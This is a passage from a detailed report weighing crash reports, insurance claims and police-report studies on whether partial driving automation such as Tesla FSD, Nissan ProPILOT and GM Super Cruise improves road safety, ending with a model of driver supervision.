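| All involved FSD, which covered more miles | 950 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

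The mileage is the most obvious problem, because Tesla published the 4.4 billion figure before most of the 950 crashes happened. The last two rows show the results with other mileage totals. The crash count also includes an unknown number of Autopilot crashes, while the mileage excludes Autopilot miles. This makes FSD look worse, as does the longer time window. The federal count leaves out Canadian crashes while the mileage includes Canada, which makes FSD look better. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so the closeness of 4.6 and 5.3 doesn't confirm Tesla's rate.

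The calculation gives reason to doubt Motorhead's headline that FSD has become less safe than human drivers. According to Tesla's February figures, manually driven Teslas with crash-avoidance features travel 2.2 million miles per major collision. Even if all 950 crashes involved FSD, its crash rate would be that high only if it had driven no more than 2.1 billion miles in the nine months. Hardware 4 cars alone drove 1.9 billion FSD miles in the first ten months of 2025, and use of FSD has grown since. Its raw crash rate is therefore probably still lower than that of manual driving, though this comparison is subject to all the doubts about when drivers choose to use FSD.

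### The dispute over what to collect

NHTSA received 14 comments on its plan to renew the reporting requirements in 2026, most of them supportive. Consumer Reports backed the renewal but asked NHTSA to make companies disclose how crashes happened unless the details are real trade secrets. It also asked NHTSA to require any company that can receive data from its cars to find and report crashes, instead of waiting to hear of them.

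The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants NHTSA to stop collecting reports on partial automation. It argues that the driver remains in control of these cars and that NHTSA can rely on consumer complaints and its older early-warning reporting system. If the requirement stays, the group wants a five-second window, as in the United Nations rules that Europe uses, and five business days to report.

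NHTSA's older early-warning reports are a poor substitute. The agency points out that they arrive only quarterly, depend on someone making a claim, and do not identify cars with partial automation. The proposed five-second window would miss some crashes that happen after the driver takes over. A better compromise would be to keep the 30-second window and record when the automation switched off, so that analysts could apply either window.

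The Alliance, a trade group, complains mainly about cost. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, or about 8,100 hours a year for partial automation, including updates. At its average labor cost of $126 an hour, that is roughly $1 million across the industry. The Alliance objects that this ignores the work of screening out crashes that aren't reportable. Its members received about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022, and partial automation is spreading to more cars. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but even an hour on each of those 18,000 would add only about $2.3 million a year. The Alliance has a stronger case that a requirement covering most new cars should go through the normal process for making regulations, and NHTSA now plans to use that process.

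Both critics and carmakers recognize that the lack of mileage data limits what the reports can show. The Alliance cited this as a reason to doubt the data's value but did not propose supplying the mileage, and Consumer Reports did not ask for it. Other commenters did, as did Senators Markey and Blumenthal in their June letter. NHTSA had already declined in May to require it. The agency described the order as an early-warning system that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could request mileage during an investigation.

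Adding mileage data alone could make comparisons between manufacturers more misleading. A company that learns of only a quarter of its crashes would appear to have a quarter of its true crash rate, and precise mileage would make that false rate look reliable. Consumer Reports' proposed requirement that manufacturers detect crashes would have to come first, or at the same time. Tesla's cars already transmit crash and mileage data, so for Tesla, mileage split by system and road type would be useful immediately.

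### What the reports can show without mileage

A handful of similar crashes can reveal a possible defect, whatever the total mileage. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds partial automation to other companies' cars, over five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026). The two Teslas that stopped in freeway lanes also merit a closer look, although two crashes do not establish a defect. NHTSA says that reports on partial automation have informed numerous investigations, which was its main reason for refusing to drop the reporting requirement.

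Researchers can also compare the mix of crash types. Jang did this for driverless cars by sorting their crashes into the categories that federal statistics use for human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes he included. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

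Such shares can't show whether a system crashes less often overall. For any crash type,

ratio of shares = rate ratio for that type ÷ rate ratio for all crashes.

A ratio of 0.4 could mean that a system has 60% fewer crashes of that type and the same number overall, or that it has 20% fewer of that type and twice as many overall. Comparing the mix of crash types shows engineers and investigators where a system is relatively strong or weak, but not whether it makes driving safer.

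Rear-end crashes allow a more informative test. Each involves one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so human drivers as a whole strike and are struck equally often. If a system's cars are struck about as often per mile as other cars, the number of times they are struck can be used in place of mileage. Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.12.

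Mileage data support that result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Those figures imply a ratio of 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15, well within Jang's margin of error.

The same test could work for partial automation. Tesla does not redact the car's movement before the crash or its points of contact. Crashes in which the Tesla was the striking car and those in which it was struck also come from the same driving, so differences in mileage and road type matter less. However, a system that brakes for no reason gets its cars struck more often, which would improve the ratio while making the road more dangerous. Tesla also learns of airbag deployments more reliably in its own cars than in others. Because front airbags are more likely to deploy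 in the striking car, its reports probably miss more crashes in which the Tesla was struck, which would make the ratio look worse. Comparing the result with manually driven Teslas on the same kinds of road would reduce this airbag bias, but NHTSA does not collect reports on manual driving.

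## Insurance claims for cars with and without partial automation

Insurance claims avoid two weaknesses of the federal crash reports. People file claims to get paid, whether or not the car can transmit data, and insurers know how many cars they cover and for how long. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister body of IIHS, pools claims from companies that write about 85% of US private passenger car insurance, so it can compare claim rates for cars with and without a given system. But the claims don't show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on.

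### How HLDI compares cars

Partial automation is often an optional extra, so HLDI asks the manufacturer which individual cars have it. Insurers supply the postcode where the owner keeps the car and the age, sex and marital status of the "rated driver", whose details they use to set the premium. HLDI processes about 320 million insurance records a month, but they contain little about how each crash happened.

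HLDI measures exposure in insured vehicle years and analyzes five types of coverage separately. One crash can lead to claims under several of them.

| Coverage | What it pays for | Where HLDI analyzes it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Damage to the insured driver's own car | All states |
| Property damage liability | Damage an at-fault driver causes to other people's vehicles and property | All states except Michigan |
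| Bodily injury liability | Injuries an at-fault driver causes to other people | 33 states |
| Medical payment | Injuries to people in the insured car | The same 33 states |
| Personal injury protection | Injuries to people in the insured car, whoever was at fault | 17 "no-fault" states |

Property damage liability claims are the most informative for systems that keep a gap to the car ahead, because a driver who rear-ends another car usually has to pay for the damage to it.

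HLDI then uses a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding other recorded factors constant. In simplified form,

claims per insured vehicle year = baseline × place factor × driver factor × model factor × feature factors.

A feature factor of 0.88 means 12% fewer claims. The adjustment matters because claim rates vary more between drivers than they do with most features. Among owners of Nissan Rogues, for example, single people had 21% more collision claims than married people, other things being equal. But the model does not include annual mileage, road type or income, so it can't adjust for differences between buyers in these.

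### The Nissan Rogue

Until 2019, HLDI could not separate the effect of partial automation from that of the crash-avoidance features that carmakers sell with it. It could do so for the Rogue because Nissan added the car's features in stages and, in 2018, offered ProPILOT Assist as a separate option on the most expensive version. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) estimated ProPILOT's effect beyond that of the car's other systems, including adaptive cruise control. The last column below is an added estimate, calculated from the width of the interval, of how many claims from ProPILOT cars each result is based on.

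| Coverage, December 2019 | Change with ProPILOT | 95% interval | Approximate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1% | −9% to +7% | 570 |
| Property damage liability | −12% | −23% to +1% | 200 |
| Bodily injury liability | −43% | −70% to +10% | 9 |
| Medical payment | −30% | −58% to +16% | 15 |
| Personal injury protection | −28% | −47% to −2% | 40 |

HLDI concluded that early evidence showed ProPILOT was "preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Only the reduction in personal injury protection claims was statistically significant, and HLDI had run 15 regressions per feature, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance. The most striking reduction, in bodily injury claims, is based on about nine claims.

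HLDI was unsure how ProPILOT could have produced the reductions. Its earlier studies had found no consistent benefit from systems that warn of or correct lane departures, so it expected little benefit from lane centring. It suggested ProPILOT might encourage people to use adaptive cruise control more often, since drivers in a trial of the Volvo S90 had used partial automation three times as much as cruise control alone. However, Rogues with adaptive cruise control had 4% more property damage claims than those without it (interval −2% to +11%). HLDI thought the way Nissan bundled the features might have hidden a benefit, because adaptive cruise control had reduced these claims by 8% on three other Nissan models.

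In 2021 HLDI studied the Rogue again, this time including the 2019 model year. IIHS reports that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced property damage claims by 8%, and that neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT added any benefit. Changes in collision claims were small for all the systems.

The main difference between the two studies was probably the amount of data on ProPILOT. In the 2019 study, cars with AEB made up 43% of the 462,000 insured vehicle years, and the estimate for AEB later changed only from 9% to 8%. Cars with ProPILOT made up only 2%, or about 9,000 vehicle years, so a modest number of new claims could change the result. The buyers may have changed too. Nissan tended to introduce features on its most expensive Rogues and offer them on cheaper ones a year later, so the first ProPILOT owners may have been unusually low-risk customers.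 For property damage, the 2021 result doesn't contradict the 2019 one, because the 2019 interval included no effect.

### BMW and Mini

HLDI has much more data on BMWs and Minis from model years 2013 to 2017, about eight million insured vehicle years. BMW sold its front crash prevention features in four packages, each adding to the one before. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compares cars with each package to cars with none.

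| Package | Collision claims (95% interval) | Property damage claims (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision and lane departure warnings | +1% (−4% to +6%) | +3% (−5% to +11%) |
| The same, plus AEB | −7% (−9% to −5%) | −13% (−16% to −10%) |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | −7% (−14% to +1%) | −25% (−35% to −13%) |
| The same, plus lane centring and front cross-traffic alert | −9% (−11% to −6%) | −25% (−29% to −21%) |

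The last package, Driving Assistant Plus, provides partial automation. Cars with it had 25% fewer property damage claims, but partial automation can't explain all of that reduction, because cars with AEB alone already had 13% fewer. The relative claim rates with and without lane centring were almost identical, at 0.750 and 0.753.

That ratio is far less precise than it appears in the table. Very few BMWs had adaptive cruise control without lane centring, and the width of their interval implies they had fewer than 200 property damage claims. Combining the two intervals puts the effect of lane centring between about 15% fewer property damage claims and 16% more. For collision claims, the range is 10% fewer to 6% more.

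The figures for property damage changed little as data accumulated. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2019), an earlier version with a quarter less exposure, put the reduction at 27% for cars with adaptive cruise control and 26% for cars that also had lane centring. The injury figures were less stable. Cars with adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had 37% fewer bodily injury claims in the earlier study, which was statistically significant, and 26% fewer in the later one, which was not. ProPILOT's early injury results also came from a small group of cars, so they may have been just as unstable.

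### How total claims can hide a real benefit

HLDI counts every claim on a car, but partial automation can prevent a crash only while it is engaged. If a share *s* of claims arises in such driving and the system prevents a share *e* of those, then

reduction in total claims = *s* × *e*.

If a system is used in driving that produces 10% of claims, and it prevents 30% of crashes while engaged, it reduces total claims by 3% (0.10 × 0.30). The range for BMW's lane centring, from 15% fewer property damage claims to 16% more, is about ten times as wide as that 3% reduction. The 2019 range for ProPILOT was 24 percentage points wide.

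Ten percent is probably too high for a highway system. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, most insurance claims come from low-speed incidents in parking lots. In the naturalistic study that Goodall used, highways accounted for 28% of miles but only about 10% of all crashes and 16% of those serious enough to report to the police. If a driver engaged the system for half of all highway miles, those miles might therefore account for 5% to 8% of claims.

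HLDI would need about 8,500 claims from cars with the system to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% reduction, even with an unlimited number of comparison cars. The first ProPILOT study had about 570 collision claims and 200 property damage claims from cars with the system.

HLDI recognized this problem in 2019 and wrote that the true effect of ProPILOT might be much greater than its estimate. But HLDI would be just as unlikely to notice harm, because a system that caused 30% more crashes while engaged would raise total claims by 3%. The claims data therefore don't justify IIHS president David Harkey's comparison of partial automation to "power windows or heated seats", although he also relied on a study of police-reported crashes involving the same cars.

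The formula also sets an upper limit on the benefit. If a tenth of claims come from driving with the system on, preventing all of them would reduce total claims by only 10%. ProPILOT's apparent reductions of 28% to 43% in injury claims are far above that limit. Serious injuries may be more concentrated on highways than minor damage is, but even a perfect system could achieve those reductions only if it were used in driving that would otherwise produce more than a quarter of injury claims. Chance and differences between buyers are more plausible explanations.

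The same reasoning applies to BMW. Cars with Driving Assistant Plus, which adds adaptive cruise control and lane centring, had about 14% fewer property damage claims than cars with only warnings and AEB (range 8% to 19%). That is more than partial automation could plausibly achieve, since it is used mainly on highways. Better emergency braking could account for much of the difference, because it works whether or not the driver has switched on partial automation. IIHS notes that BMWs with partial automation also had more advanced front crash prevention, and on some BMWs a radar sensor allows AEB to work at highway speeds as well as in town.

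### Tesla's Autopilot

HLDI studied the Tesla Model S in 2017, and IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) summarizes the results. HLDI first compared cars from 2014 to 2016 that had Tesla's original set of sensors with cars from 2012 to 2014 that did not. The cars with the sensors had 11% fewer property damage claims and 21% fewer bodily injury claims. HLDI has found similar reductions for crash-avoidance features from other carmakers. But claims for injuries to people inside the Tesla were 29% higher under medical payment coverage and 39% higher under personal injury protection, and HLDI could not explain why.

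To isolate Autopilot's effect, HLDI compared claims before and after the October 2015 software update, which NHTSA had credited with a 40% drop in crashes that set off an airbag. Collision claims fell by 13%, while claims under the other four types of coverage did not change significantly. If such serious crashes had fallen by 40%, injury claims should have fallen too, although the study may have been too small to detect the drop.

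The 13% reduction is weak evidence that Autopilot reduces claims. HLDI did not know which owners had paid for Autopilot, so the "after" group included cars that never had it. The "before" period lasted only nine months, and Tesla did not activate AEB until about two months into it. The update also added automatic parking and side-collision avoidance.

The size of the reduction is another reason for doubt. If about a tenth of collision claims come from highway crashes, Autopilot could not have prevented 13% of all collision claims, particularly when some of the cars didn't have it. Automatic parking might have contributed, since drivers can claim for damage to their own cars after scraping a wall or post. Chance or some other change between the two periods could also explain the reduction.

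### Newer systems

The most recent study in HLDI's series, *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), covers more than 11 million insured vehicle years and six bundles of features. Some bundles include adaptive cruise control but none includes lane centring, so the study does not test partial automation. Bundles with more features generally had fewer claims. Automatic braking in reverse gave a particularly large benefit, because it prevents the parking-lot collisions that dominate insurance claims.

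One bundle added a system that checks for signs of fatigue or inattention and prompts the driver to take a break, but claims did not fall any further. HLDI suggests this may be because the system works only on roads with lane markings and at speeds of 41 to 86 mph. Crashes that happen when the system is inactive could therefore hide a benefit in the claims data, as they could for partial automation.

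There appears to be no published claims study of hands-free systems such as Super Cruise and BlueCruise, or of FSD. The Nissan and BMW results may not apply to these newer systems, which can do more.

Claims data would suit FSD better than the older systems because people also use FSD on city streets. If owners used it in driving that produces 30% of their claims, and it halved crashes there, total claims would fall by 15%. With a large comparison group, HLDI would need only about 300 claims from cars with FSD to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The main difficulty would be finding out which owners had FSD in each month, since they can buy or cancel it without changing the car, but Tesla has those records. Owners who pay for FSD may still differ from those who don't, so HLDI would do best to compare the same cars before and after their owners subscribed, with other Teslas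 over the same months as a control group.

### What insurers charge for automated miles

Fewer claims do not necessarily make a car cheaper to insure, because sensors make repairs more expensive. In a commentary reported in CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI's Moore Says Crash Avoidance Systems Lower Overall Losses* (2026), HLDI's Matt Moore argues that crash-avoidance systems prevent enough claims to outweigh the added repair costs. The BMW figures are consistent with his argument. Per insured vehicle year, insurers paid 28% less for property damage and 9% less for collision damage for cars with Driving Assistant Plus than for cars with none of the packages. For ProPILOT, HLDI's 2019 estimate was a 2% increase in total collision payments, with an interval from 10% less to 15% more, so insurers had no clear reason to charge more or less.

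Insurers would need more detailed data to charge different rates for automated miles and miles driven by a person. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), which discusses Waymo's driverless cars, reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a US trade group, says insurers first need credible figures on repair costs and on the frequency, severity and causes of losses. Partial automation calls for more caution because the insurer also has to know whether the system was on and whether the driver had just taken over.

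Lemonade offers a discount for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), but without published losses, the discount is not evidence that FSD prevents crashes. An insurer might offer one to attract Tesla owners, or because it expects claims to fall, even if it does not yet have data showing that they do.

Even a discount based on actual losses would not show whether FSD improves safety, because an insurer can predict claims without knowing what causes them. If people mostly use FSD on easy roads in good weather, those miles will be cheap to insure even if FSD has no effect. An insurer could still provide useful evidence by publishing claims and mileage for the same customers with FSD on and off, separated by road type. These figures would include injuries, which Tesla does not publish, and many collisions too minor to set off an airbag.

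## Police-reported crashes for cars with and without partial automation

Police reports record where and how a crash happened, which insurance claims mostly don't. Researchers can therefore use them to separate the highway crashes that partial automation might prevent from others, such as parking-lot crashes. But police reports rarely show whether the driver had switched the system on.

### Nissan and BMW crashes in 17 states

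*Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) took this approach with the Nissan and BMW models that HLDI had studied. Jessica Cicchino heads research at IIHS, which funded the work. She linked the manufacturers' equipment records to police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. The records covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, and BMWs and Minis from model years 2013 to 2017.

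She counted rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the car ahead, which adaptive cruise control might prevent, and lane-departure crashes, which lane centring might prevent. The lane-departure crashes were single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. She left out lane departures in which a driver was deliberately changing lanes, merging or turning.

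HLDI estimated the miles driven from odometer readings taken at services, inspections and sales. Cicchino then compared crashes per mile, holding state, model year and the driver's age and sex constant. The comparison used negative binomial regression, a statistical model for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. The main results are for limited-access highways, such as interstates and freeways.

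| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes on highways | Crashes | Adjusted change from cars with none of these features (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| None of these features | 525 | – |
| Forward collision warning and AEB | 422 | −49% (−64% to −29%) |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 107 | −54% (−69% to −33%) |
| The same, plus lane centring (ProPILOT Assist) | 73 | −62% (−76% to −41%) |

Most of the 62% reduction came from AEB, which every car with ProPILOT also had. Rogues with ProPILOT had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with only the warning and AEB. Rogues with adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had 10% fewer, with a range from 31% fewer to 18% more.

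Lane-departure crashes followed a similar pattern. Lane keeping assistance, which briefly steers a car back when it starts to leave its lane, had no statistically significant effect by itself. Rogues with both ProPILOT and lane keeping assistance had 34% fewer of these crashes than Rogues with neither, and 25% fewer than those with lane keeping assistance alone. IIHS gave the first figure as 44% in its press release, but the table in Cicchino's paper supports 34%.

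The BMW results were weaker. Cars with Driving Assistant Plus had 11% fewer lane departures on highways than cars with lane keeping assistance alone, but the estimate ranges from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino did not analyze BMW rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking.

### Why Cicchino did not credit ProPILOT

If ProPILOT caused the reductions, they should appear mainly on highways, where people use it. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle, and drivers seldom use such systems on residential streets. Cicchino therefore repeated the analysis for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less.

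| Rogues with ProPILOT compared with Rogues with crash-avoidance features alone | Rear-end crashes (95% range) | Lane departures (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | −26% (−45% to 0%) | −25% (−44% to 0%) |
| Roads with limits of 35 mph or less | −43% (−59% to −20%) | −31% (−49% to −7%) |
| Highways in the dark, including dawn and dusk | – | −43% (−65% to −6%) |

The reductions were larger on the slow roads. Something about the ProPILOT cars or their owners other than adaptive cruise control probably accounts for much of the difference. ProPILOT's adaptive cruise control does work at low speeds, but on the same roads, Rogues with adaptive cruise control and no lane centring had 12.1 rear-end crashes per 100 million miles, almost the same as the 12.0 for Rogues with only the warning and AEB.

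Headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues of these years came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. Cicchino could not tell which headlights each car had. In other IIHS research, cars with headlights rated "acceptable" had about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ones. That is much less than the 43% reduction in the dark, though within the wide range around that estimate. Headlights are a poor explanation for the rear-end results, since the car ahead has its own lights. Buyers of cars with ProPILOT may also have been safer drivers, as they may have been in HLDI's first study of the system.

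If the gap on slow roads reflects every difference between the two groups except the automation, then dividing the highway rate ratio by the slow-road ratio gives ProPILOT's effect on highways. For rear-end crashes, the result is 0.74 ÷ 0.57, or 30% more crashes with ProPILOT, but the 95% range runs from 17% fewer to twice as many. For lane departures, the same calculation gives 9% more, with a 95% range from 28% fewer to 65% more.

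The slow-road test also has a flaw, which Cicchino acknowledges. She knew the cars' total mileage but not their mileage on each type of road. If ProPILOT buyers drove more on highways, her method would understate the benefit on highways and overstate it on slow roads. For example, if highways made up 40% of their miles, compared with 30% for other Rogue owners, and their slow-road share was proportionally lower, their rear-end crashes per mile would be about 45% lower on highways and a third lower on slow roads. That is closer to the pattern one would expect if the automation worked. The test is a good reason not to credit ProPILOT with the whole reduction, but it can't show that ProPILOT had no effect.

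### Whether the study could have found a benefit

The ProPILOT results come from 73 rear-end crashes and 69 lane departures on highways, and the BMW result from 72 lane departures. Nobody knows how often these drivers used the systems. In a trial that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's similar system for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version.

If drivers used the system for 20% of their highway driving, even a perfect system would reduce rear-end crashes on highways by only about 20%. With margins of error as wide as Cicchino's, that reduction would have about a 30% chance of being statistically significant. A system that prevented 30% of crashes while engaged would reduce crashes by 6%, and detecting that reliably would take about 2,000 crashes of equipped cars.

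By the same arithmetic, even a perfect system could not achieve ProPILOT's apparent 26% reduction in rear-end crashes at 20% use. Either Rogue owners used ProPILOT much more than the Volvo drivers used their system, or some of the reduction came from chance or from other differences between the cars and their owners.

The study is also limited by the age of the cars, which were five to 11 years old when it came out. Cicchino notes that Nissan and BMW have since replaced these early designs. IIHS argues that the many years of data make the findings more compelling. That is true for AEB, where the data included hundreds of crashes, but cars with partial automation had only about 70 crashes of each type.

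### Is it a convenience feature?

Cicchino concludes that people should think of partial automation as a convenience feature "unless there is strong evidence otherwise". This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof. A carmaker that advertises a safety benefit should have evidence for it, and a buyer should not pay for ProPILOT expecting fewer crashes.

IIHS went further in its press release, stating that partial automation in these cars "doesn't confer additional safety benefits" beyond those of crash-avoidance features. The study can't support that. Cicchino found no benefit she could confidently attribute to the automation, but her data are compatible with a substantial benefit while the system is engaged, and with substantial harm. IIHS's president also compared partial automation to heated seats, which understates the possible harm because heated seats don't give drivers a reason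 to stop watching the road. Cicchino warns that misuse could increase crash risk.

She argues more convincingly that any benefit from a highway system must be small relative to all crashes. In 2021, rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of US police-reported crashes. A system that drivers used for half their interstate miles could therefore prevent at most about 3% of all police-reported crashes, and AEB and lane keeping assistance already prevent some of those. But this limit applies to crashes of all severities, and the limit for deaths could be higher because highway crashes happen at high speeds.

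### Lane centring in a much larger dataset

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools equipment records from carmakers and links them to police reports. According to NHTSA's overview, *PARTS*, the US Department of Transportation fully funds the program and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation analyzes the data. Carmakers help choose the research questions, and everyone must agree on decisions. Tesla has joined, but its cars are not in the studies described here.

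PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers and crashes in 16 states. For lane centring, the relevant crashes are those in which a single vehicle left the road. PARTS had no mileage for this study, so it used crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a measure of exposure, on the assumption that the feature doesn't affect them:

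odds ratio = (road departures ÷ times struck from behind, equipped cars) ÷ (the same ratio for unequipped cars).

The method easily detects large effects. For AEB, PARTS found a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes, with a range of only 48% to 50%. A later PARTS analysis that used actual mileage found almost the same reduction.

The results for lane centring depend heavily on adjustment. PARTS's raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.60 for cars with lane departure warning, lane keeping assistance and lane centring, an apparent 40% reduction. After PARTS adjusted for the driver, the road, the weather and the vehicle's type and age, the reduction was 4%. Because the adjustment removed nine-tenths of the apparent reduction, a small error in the adjustment could create or hide a reduction of 4%.

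PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), published that November, breaks down the results by severity.

| Reduction in road departures (95% range) | Without lane centring | With lane centring |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 5.3% (3.1% to 7.4%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 7.4%) |
| Moderate or worse injury | 9.2% (5.1% to 13.2%) | 10.6% (4.9% to 15.9%) |
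| Fatal or serious injury | not significant | 12% (0.9% to 21.2%) |

The cars in both columns had lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance, and both groups are compared with cars that had none of the three features. The difference between the columns is therefore the best available estimate of what lane centring adds. Combining the ranges puts its effect between roughly 3% fewer road departures and 5% more. For crashes with at least a moderate injury, the range is about 9% fewer to 6% more. The significant result for fatal and serious crashes compares cars with all three features to cars with none, so it is not evidence for lane centring specifically.

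These ranges are far narrower than Cicchino's, but they too are based on what equipment the cars had, not whether drivers were using it, so the benefit or harm while lane centring is on could be much larger. Some of the cars also had lane centring that was not part of a Level 2 system, so this is an imperfect test of partial automation.

The number of control crashes, in which a car is hit from behind, may also be a poor measure of how much it drives where road departures happen. Cars tend to leave the road in rural areas with high speed limits, whereas rear-end crashes are more common elsewhere.

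In the January study, the package with lane centring was least effective where the speed limit was above 65 mph, though one would expect it to help most there. PARTS called its speed-limit results unintuitive, and the November analysis of nearly the same data showed no clear difference by speed limit.

The newest study in the series, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which crashed cars were unusually likely to have a given feature. Cars with the lane centring package were overrepresented in road departures among drivers aged 65 and over, and on roads with three lanes or with five or more. These findings give engineers conditions to investigate, but PARTS did not estimate effectiveness. The results show only that any benefit of lane centring might be smaller for older drivers, not that it makes them crash more.

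### GM's Super Cruise

One police-report study did find out whether partial automation was on. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs with Super Cruise to Cadillacs that had similar crash-avoidance features but no Super Cruise. GM funded the study and employed three of its five authors. The other two were at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI).

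Police reports from 12 states yielded 276 usable crashes on roads where GM's Super Cruise works, but only 18 involved cars that had it. Eleven of those 18 were relevant types of rear-end or lane departure crashes. For eight of the 11, GM could determine from data the cars had transmitted whether the system was on. It was on around the time of one, a rear-end crash, but its role in that crash was unclear.

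Drivers used Super Cruise for about 18% of their travel on compatible highways, so one crash in eight with it engaged is about what we would expect if it had no effect. But the 95% range for that proportion is 0.3% to 53%, so the crash rate with Super Cruise engaged could be anywhere from 98% lower than with it off to five times as high. Drivers also tend to engage it in lighter traffic, so even a clearly lower rate would not by itself have shown a benefit.

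The comparison of Cadillacs with and without Super Cruise was also inconclusive. Relative to the number of cars struck from behind, used as the measure of exposure, those with the system had 58% more sideswipes on compatible roads (range 31% fewer to 261% more) and 41% fewer rear-end crashes (87% fewer to 160% more). They also seemed to have more sideswipes on roads where Super Cruise doesn't work, so the system probably wasn't the reason.

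Leslie and colleagues stress that their result is "not a definitive conclusion of 'no effect.'" They calculated that if Super Cruise prevented 20% of relevant crashes while engaged, and drivers used it for 20% of their miles on compatible roads, a comparison of cars with and without it would need about 5,000 to 14,500 crashes to detect the effect, depending on how many of the cars had it. If drivers used it twice as much, the comparison would need 1,250 to 3,600. Cicchino cites the study among the early research that found no convincing benefit, but with only 18 equipped cars, it provides almost no evidence for or against one.

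Researchers know much more about how people use Super Cruise than about its crashes. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, reports that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise engaged than in manual driving under similar conditions. In more than a quarter of the cars, drivers never used the system. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, a second study by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, was supported by NHTSA and covers 5,829 newer cars. Hard braking is only a rough substitute for crashes, since a driver who fails to notice a hazard may not brake at all.

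The latest joint study by GM and UMTRI, announced in May (UMTRI, 2026), used far more crash data, linking about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. AEB reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by 57%, and lane keeping assistance reduced road departures with injuries by 14%. The announced results don't include Super Cruise. The 2022 check of whether it was engaged covered only eight crashes. Repeating that check with many more crashes would be more informative than another comparison of cars with and without the system.

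## How well drivers supervise, and how much supervision safety requires

When partial automation makes a dangerous mistake, the car crashes only if the driver fails to catch it. A system's crash rate therefore depends on how often it fails and how often its driver catches the failure. Better software makes failures rarer, but it may also make drivers less watchful, and a large enough drop in attention would cancel the safety gain.

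### A model of supervision

Let *f* be the number of crashes per million miles that the system would have if nobody ever took over, after automatic emergency braking has done what it can. Let *m* be the share of those cases that the driver misses or notices too late. Finally, let *r* be the rate of crashes that neither could prevent, such as being hit from behind at a red light. Then

crash rate with the system engaged = *f* × *m* + *r*.

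If people driving by hand on the same roads crash at a rate *M*, the system breaks even when

*m* = (*M* − *r*) ÷ *f*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *M* is 0.5 per million miles and *r* is 0.1. Drivers can then miss at most 0.4 failures per million miles. A system that fails every 1,000 miles fails 1,000 times in a million miles, so its drivers can miss at most one failure in 2,500 (0.04%). If it fails every 100,000 miles, they can miss one in 25 (4%).

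Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with the system engaged would have to intervene ten times a year if it fails once every 1,000 miles, but only once in ten years if it fails once every 100,000 miles. The more reliable system demands much less of its driver, but it also gives the driver less practice and less reason to watch. Its remaining failures may also be harder to catch if engineers fix the common and obvious ones first.

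The psychological theory of risk allostasis predicts this loss of attention. It holds that people try to keep the demands of a task within a range they prefer. Klauer explains that when automation makes driving easier, drivers feel free to add demands, for instance by speeding up or doing something else at the same time. They may then react late. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) cites experiments in which drivers using automation responded 1 to 1.5 seconds more slowly to an unexpected failure. At 70 mph, a car travels about 150 feet in 1.5 seconds.

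An improved system is safer overall if failures fall by a larger factor than the share of them that drivers miss rises. If failures become ten times rarer, for example, the crash rate falls as long as that share rises less than tenfold. The next table uses the same values of *M* and *r*, with invented figures for what drivers miss.

| Miles between failures | Share drivers may miss | Share they do miss | Crashes per million miles |
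|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 4% | 6% | 0.7 |
| 1 million | 40% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 10 million | all | 50% | 0.15 |

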